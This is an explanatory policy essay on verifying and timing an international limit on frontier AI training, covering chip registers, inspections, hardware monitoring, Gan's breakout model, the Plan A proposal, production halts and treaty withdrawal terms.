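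Governments could begin some verification before agreeing on a limit. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path in which the United States and China first issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips. The two countries would then exchange confidential lists of their data centres each year and give notice of large training runs. Later, they would test verification methods while negotiating the limit. Inspectors could compare the earlier lists with the register and ask about any site missing from it.

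*If Anyone Builds It* does not recommend starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the danger is already too great. That worry is reasonable if governments treat information-sharing as a substitute for a limit. But the two can happen at the same time, and governments that negotiated a treaty without first exchanging data would start its 120 days knowing much less about where the chips are.

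### Which checks are ready

Most methods that could start soon depend on people and physical access. Methods that could reveal what a chip is computing without exposing its owner's secrets mostly need more development. The table combines estimates from Scher and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
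|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | Who bought chips and where they should be | Now |
| Site visits, seals and cameras | Whether declared chips are present or switched off | Now, with the host's permission |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared sites | Now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and forbidden work | Soon, with little preparation |
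| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train a large model together | Probably soon, with minor changes to existing equipment |
| Security processor added to existing chips | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version, plus installation |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | A chip's location and use, without a visit | Two to five years to develop, plus production or retrofitting |
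| Re-running declared work | Whether the operator's log is accurate | No firm date; needs computers that both sides trust |

A 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security estimated that monitoring able to resist a capable government that feared being caught would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take only months. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report, so they did not shorten the estimate. Counting from then, a secure design would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. Replacing older chips with new ones might take four more years. Scher and colleagues hope that adding the monitoring to existing chips would take only one or two years, if governments already knew where the chips were.

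In July 2026, AI company employees were still asking for tools to pace AI development, so a limit that took effect in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors and records.

Slowing the connections between groups of chips is one of the more promising early measures. Chips running a chatbot send relatively little data between groups, while chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a slow link to the outside, which could serve customers but would be of little use in a larger training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and equipment but would not need to see any code.

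Inspectors could check more directly by re-running declared work. The operator keeps a log of everything its chips do. Inspectors pick some entries at random, run the same programs on the same data in a trusted data centre, and see whether the results match. They then add up the chip time they have verified and check that what remains is too little for a forbidden run.

An operator can rule out a training run of 10^24 operations only if very little of its chip time is unaccounted for. Such a run takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s at full speed, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. The operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent of its chip time each month, or about 99.6 per cent if it had 100,000 chips. Inspectors would also have to keep a running total, because a developer could save a partly trained model and continue the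 next month.

Baker and colleagues group the main verification methods into six "layers". One uses security features inside chips, two use devices outside the chips that record network traffic or measurements such as power use, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They based their analysis on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that violators could get round the three hardware-based layers until engineers have done much more work.

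The study describes the layers as largely independent, which would make several imperfect methods effective together. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87.5 per cent. In practice the chances are linked, because a small team of loyal people at an isolated site would be less likely to produce a whistleblower or to reveal the project in an interview. The study also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so its conclusions do not extend to clusters near the treaty's 16-chip limit.

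### What a freeze can show

Suppose a government agrees to stop large training runs while the register is incomplete and the better monitoring tools are still being developed. Within days, inspectors could visit its largest data centres, count the chips and seal any equipment that was switched off. They would then have good evidence that those sites were not training a forbidden model.

They would not know whether the government had another site, as North Korea did for uranium enrichment. How much this matters depends on the limit. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s running at full speed could reach 10^24 operations in just over two days, but would need almost eight months to reach 10^26. A freeze at the known sites would therefore give more assurance against the largest training runs than against runs just above the drafts' ceiling.

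Inspectors also could not tell from a count of chips which models the government's laboratories had already trained, or whether researchers had found ways to train a new one with less computing. The drafts restrict such research and provide for interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could speak to a large share of them. It is harder to predict whether those people would speak freely. The drafts would offer them asylum abroad and cancel any contract that forbade them to report a violation.

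The drafts allow 120 days for the baseline declaration of a country's chips, which also looks short next to the Korean case, where the IAEA wanted three to four years to check one small nuclear programme. Chips are easier to check in that they have serial numbers and recent sales records, but other governments should still treat the register on day 120 as a first draft and expect both honest and dishonest corrections.

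### Inspection and secrets

A data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' private data and a government's military work. Governments and companies will object that an inspector could steal these, or learn enough to help a rival. The objection is strongest while a limit is new, because the verification methods ready by then are the most intrusive. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet, so a government that wants a limit soon would have to let more foreign inspectors into its data centres than one that could wait for better tools.

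The drafts include several safeguards. The inspected government would have to approve the members of a challenge inspection team. When inspectors review a planned training run, staff would supervise and log their access to the data. Under the later draft, the inspectors could not take away storage devices or data. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting inspectors wait outside certain factories and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles that came out.

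Lighter inspection at sensitive sites is probably necessary to get governments to sign, but it gives them a reason to call more sites sensitive. Scher and colleagues also warn that other countries may see lighter inspection as unfair. A fixed limit on how much computing power each country could keep at sensitive sites would reduce both problems.

Technology could eventually protect secrets better. Some Nvidia chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs a program in a sealed environment. In principle, both sides could approve a program that tests a model without revealing the model to the inspectors or the test to the developer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Baker and colleagues would also limit monitoring to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any use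 of monitoring equipment to shut chips down.

None of this hides where the chips are. Scher and colleagues want chips in a small number of declared sites partly because other governments could disable them more easily if a country broke the treaty. The country concerned might see the register as a list of targets, much as Iran may have seen a uranium inventory in 2025. The later draft would also pass everything the treaty's technical body learned to the United States and China, while the earlier one keeps information about declared training runs inside the agency unless it finds a violation. Countries that distrust both powers would probably prefer the earlier version.

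Under the drafts, if an owner will not let inspectors see what a site is computing, and the available methods cannot show that its chips are doing permitted work, the owner must switch them off. Inspectors could use seals and power meters to confirm that the chips are off, without seeing any code or data. The owner would lose a great deal of money by leaving a large data centre idle, and so would have a strong reason to help develop a better method of verification.

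## How does delay change the enforceability of an AI limit?

In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two rival countries that paused AI development together could sustain the agreement for about 19 months. After that, a country that cheated could catch up so quickly that the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than the agreement was worth. The exact timing depends on numbers that Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose for illustration, but the reason behind it is more general. While countries keep installing chips, a secret project that starts later has more computing power.

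### Gan's model

In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop making AI more capable and to continue safety research. The follower might then secretly resume development, which is called a breakout. It would advance quickly at first, with 81 per cent of its initial progress coming from copying methods the leader already uses. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up. The response window, w, is the time the leader has to discover the breakout and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it.

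Each country has four possible payoffs.

| Payoff | What happens | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (C) | Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Breakout (T) | The country advances and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Race (R) | Both countries advance | 1.0 |
| Waiting (S) | The country stays paused while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over the AI-dominated future a value of 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

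With these payoffs, each country would do better to advance whatever the other did, and both would end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5. Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a breakout in progress. If detections come at random, the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught gets R, because its rival restarts. A country that is not caught gets T. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

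C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T.

Subtracting R from both sides gives C − R ≥ e^(−mw)(T − R). Taking logarithms then gives the minimum rate of monitoring:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to deter one.

The amount of monitoring, m, also has a maximum. Each country pays η per unit of monitoring and will join only if C − ηm is at least R, the value of racing. So m can be at most (C − R)/η, the gain from cooperation divided by the unit cost of monitoring. An agreement is possible only if the minimum m is no higher than this maximum.

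In the baseline, T − R is 2.2 and C − R is 1.5, so ξ = ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Gan sets η at 27, so the maximum detection rate is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 detections a month. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, deterring a breakout requires a higher detection rate than the countries are willing to support.

### Why the window shrinks

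The follower's window starts at 12 months, well above the critical value. But Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. A follower that breaks out later therefore has more chips to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (detections a month) | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
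|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but after paying them, cooperation would be worth only 0.70, compared with 1.0 for racing. Neither country would have become more capable since the start, so a government that watched only the gap between the best models would see no warning.

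The model calculates the monitoring needed to make a breakout unattractive, which is much less than preventing one would take. To deter a breakout at the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, so 68 per cent of attempts would succeed. That might be enough for an ordinary arms agreement, but it would be a poor basis for a ban on superintelligence, where one success could be catastrophic. To cut the success rate to 10 per cent, the countries would need about 0.19 detections a month, three and a half times the most they would accept.

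### What changes the date

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
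| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

Gan's example assumes a planned 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then, the pause is so close to ending that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would make cooperation safer. In the baseline, the follower's safety research progresses at half the leader's rate. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matching the leader's rate lowers the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying that reduction to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement would still last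 longer than in the baseline if this added less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. It would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the agreement could not start. At half that cost, it could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

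If the two countries also had equally capable models, a secret project would immediately put the country running it ahead. The window would then depend on how large a lead that country needed before the other could no longer respond. If it needed a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement would hold until month 12.4.

### How reliable the numbers are

Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control, and the results are sensitive to these payoffs. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperation, and the agreement would hold only until month 10.8.

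The risks assumed in the payoffs are also much lower than those in Gan's own simulation of AI development, where the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent with a 36-month joint pause. With those figures, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first rather stay paused than start a race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

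The model also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that broke out on the first day would pass the paused leader. But the leader would still be the first to build AI better than human experts in every field, because it would do research much faster once it restarted. If only that goal matters, the follower has little reason to break out. The model therefore fits best when a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it in a war.

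The assumption about compute can be compared with data. A doubling every six months is a fourfold increase a year. The research group Epoch AI publishes several estimates, which measure different things:

- The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The rate was about six times a year in 2023, and any further slowing since 2024 is too uncertain to confirm, Epoch AI adds.
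- The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, as Epoch AI reports. That is a doubling about every seven months.
- The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by another Epoch AI count.
- Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, but this depends on how well chips run finished models, so it says less about training.

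The second estimate is closest to the one Gan's model uses, although it covers the whole world instead of one country. If chip sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate. Gan's model therefore probably sets the final date somewhat too early. In the formula for two equal rivals, a doubling time of seven months moves that date from month 12.4 to about month 14, and a doubling time of nine months moves it to about month 17.

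### From a pause to a delay before one

Gan's model starts when both countries stop, whereas a deferred limit gives them time before they have to. Compute also grows during that time, but waiting a year does not necessarily take a year off the time the follower needs to catch up. If both countries keep racing, the leader also moves ahead, so the follower has further to go. In Gan's formula for a follower that does not copy, these two effects cancel out. A follower with equal compute that stays six months behind needs 4.4 months to catch up whether the pause starts today or in a year.

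Delay makes a limit harder to enforce if the limit is a fixed threshold, such as an amount of training compute. Suppose a country has chips equivalent to two million H100s and hides 1 per cent of them. At 40 per cent of full speed, the 20,000 hidden chips would take about 146 days to perform 10^26 operations. If the country's stock grew to 2.5 times its size in a year and it hid the same share, the run would take 58 days, and inspectors would have much less time to find it.

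Better algorithms further shorten the hidden computing time needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a capability that took 146 days of hidden computing at the start of the year would take about seven weeks at the end. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then have to monitor smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

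Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, also describes changes that governments could not reverse by agreeing on a limit later. The most serious would be the creation of a model that could automate AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. Once such a model existed, nobody could verify its deletion, so governments would have to control the chips that could run it as well as those that could train its successor. Barnett thinks the spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, and better algorithms and dangerous models almost impossible. He thinks governments could still correct weak enforcement and the political influence of AI companies.

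He concludes that governments should act early because they will not recognise the point of no return in advance. This is a good reason to be cautious about long delays, but governments cannot use it to work out whether six months or 18 is too long. That depends on what they allow in the meantime. A delay would do far more damage if companies could freely buy chips and train larger models than if governments had already frozen both.

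### Plan A and the growing stock of chips

The most detailed proposal on timing is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the plan, says superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

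The plan lets companies keep training better models between the agreement and the pause, in monitored data centres and under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, gives three reasons for not going more slowly. Arms-control agreements tend to break down, so the countries should achieve what they want within a decade or two. Inspectors are expected to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but a project using the other 1.5 per cent might gain a decisive advantage after more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, ordinary university equipment might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

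Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's baseline agreement lasts. But the plan slows compute growth to a doubling about every 18 months by then. At that rate, Gan's formula for equal rivals gives an agreement lasting until about month 31, only about half of the pause. Cheaper monitoring or matched safety research would have to sustain it for the rest.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A restricts software progress but lets the world's stock of AI compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, AI systems could use all of that compute to design their own successors. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes this process about five times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without this growth could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies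 could also immediately use a backlog of known but forbidden algorithms.

Plan A would make each country's compute easy for the other to destroy. New American data centres would be in Mongolia, close to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they received regular permission from the rival country. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and much of an economy that had come to depend on AI. A government that hesitated for a few days might be too late. In Gan's terms, responding might have a lower payoff than waiting, in which case no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout.

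Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly, because this would be easier to reverse. Governments could add chips later if it turned out to be a mistake, but they would be very reluctant to dismantle data centres worth trillions of dollars. One drawback is that software can leak to secret projects more easily than large shipments of chips can. Another is that more compute would let developers use models whose reasoning people can read, instead of more efficient ones whose reasoning they can't. Forethought is not sure which approach is safer.

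### Stopping production of training chips

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, propose a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models but could still make chips designed only to run approved ones. Some of these would have a particular model built into their circuits. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones. The professors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

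A production halt would address the cause of Gan's shrinking window. If the follower's research compute stopped growing at the start of the pause, its catch-up time would stay above 12 months throughout the halt. The longer governments waited to start the halt, the shorter the window they would preserve.

The halt would be easier to enforce than most limits because inspectors would have few places to watch. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and a secret factory could not currently produce frontier chips. China's chipmakers are a harder case because they already have hundreds of immersion lithography machines. Inspectors would need access to their factories as well as TSMC's.

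Halting production of training chips would not affect the millions already in use. The Berkeley professors acknowledge that the pause might fail without a thorough census of those chips. They also warn that the companies whose models were approved could become privileged monopolies. If governments announced the halt months in advance, buyers would stockpile chips. Production is therefore one of the best things to limit immediately, with the census and the replacement of old chips to follow.

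### Notice periods and expiry dates

An agreement also has to specify how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term with a possible two-year extension, and would let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months in case a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

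Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal is shorter than those in about 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires 12 months. Finke's period protects members from an outsider but gives them little protection from each other. It is shorter than Gan's critical window of 6.89 months, and a member planning to leave could use the notice period to prepare its staff and data centres. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if every country capable of frontier AI had joined.

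A fixed expiry date creates a similar problem for everyone at once. Finke warns that AI developers who expect an agreement to lapse will prepare beforehand for faster development. Governments might then have to restrict the preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons, offers a precedent. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave at the end of 1936. Its designers spent those two years planning the *Yamato* class, which was almost twice the limit, and builders started on the first ship in 1937.

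An agreement could avoid a known expiry date by staying in force until its members agreed that certain conditions had been met, but nobody yet knows how to define AI that is safe enough to develop. Finke would apply the limits from the first day and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on conditions or an extension, the limits would still end, so developers would have a reason to lobby against both. They would lose that incentive if the limits continued unless members voted to lift them, but fewer governments might sign such an agreement.

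### The case for waiting

Better verification is the strongest reason to wait. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months to the baseline agreement and determines whether countries with equal compute can have an agreement at all. Plan A estimates that the technology to monitor data centres might be ready in one to two years, but other researchers expect secure versions to take longer. Until then, a limit would need intrusive inspections, which governments might refuse.

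Any improvement in monitoring during a delay has to be large enough to make up for the lost time. In Gan's baseline, the response window shrinks by 52 per cent over two years, so the unit cost of monitoring would also have to fall by 52 per cent to keep the agreement as affordable as it was at the start. The figure could be higher or lower for a delay before a pause, depending on how quickly hidden chips and better algorithms accumulate. Governments can also fund monitoring research and begin tracking chips without waiting for a limit, as Barnett recommends.

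Waiting might also bring broader consent. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today but might accept it once they believe the alternative is a race to catastrophe. A limit imposed before then could collapse at the next election and make a second attempt harder. If more countries joined, members would have less reason to fear an outsider and would not need Finke's short notice period.

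Delay may make it harder to get consent to a limit. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power, and people and armed forces to become more dependent on AI. The United States and China could probably bring most other countries into an agreement now, because they lead in AI and have many allies. If several more countries built frontier models during the delay, each of them would have to agree too.
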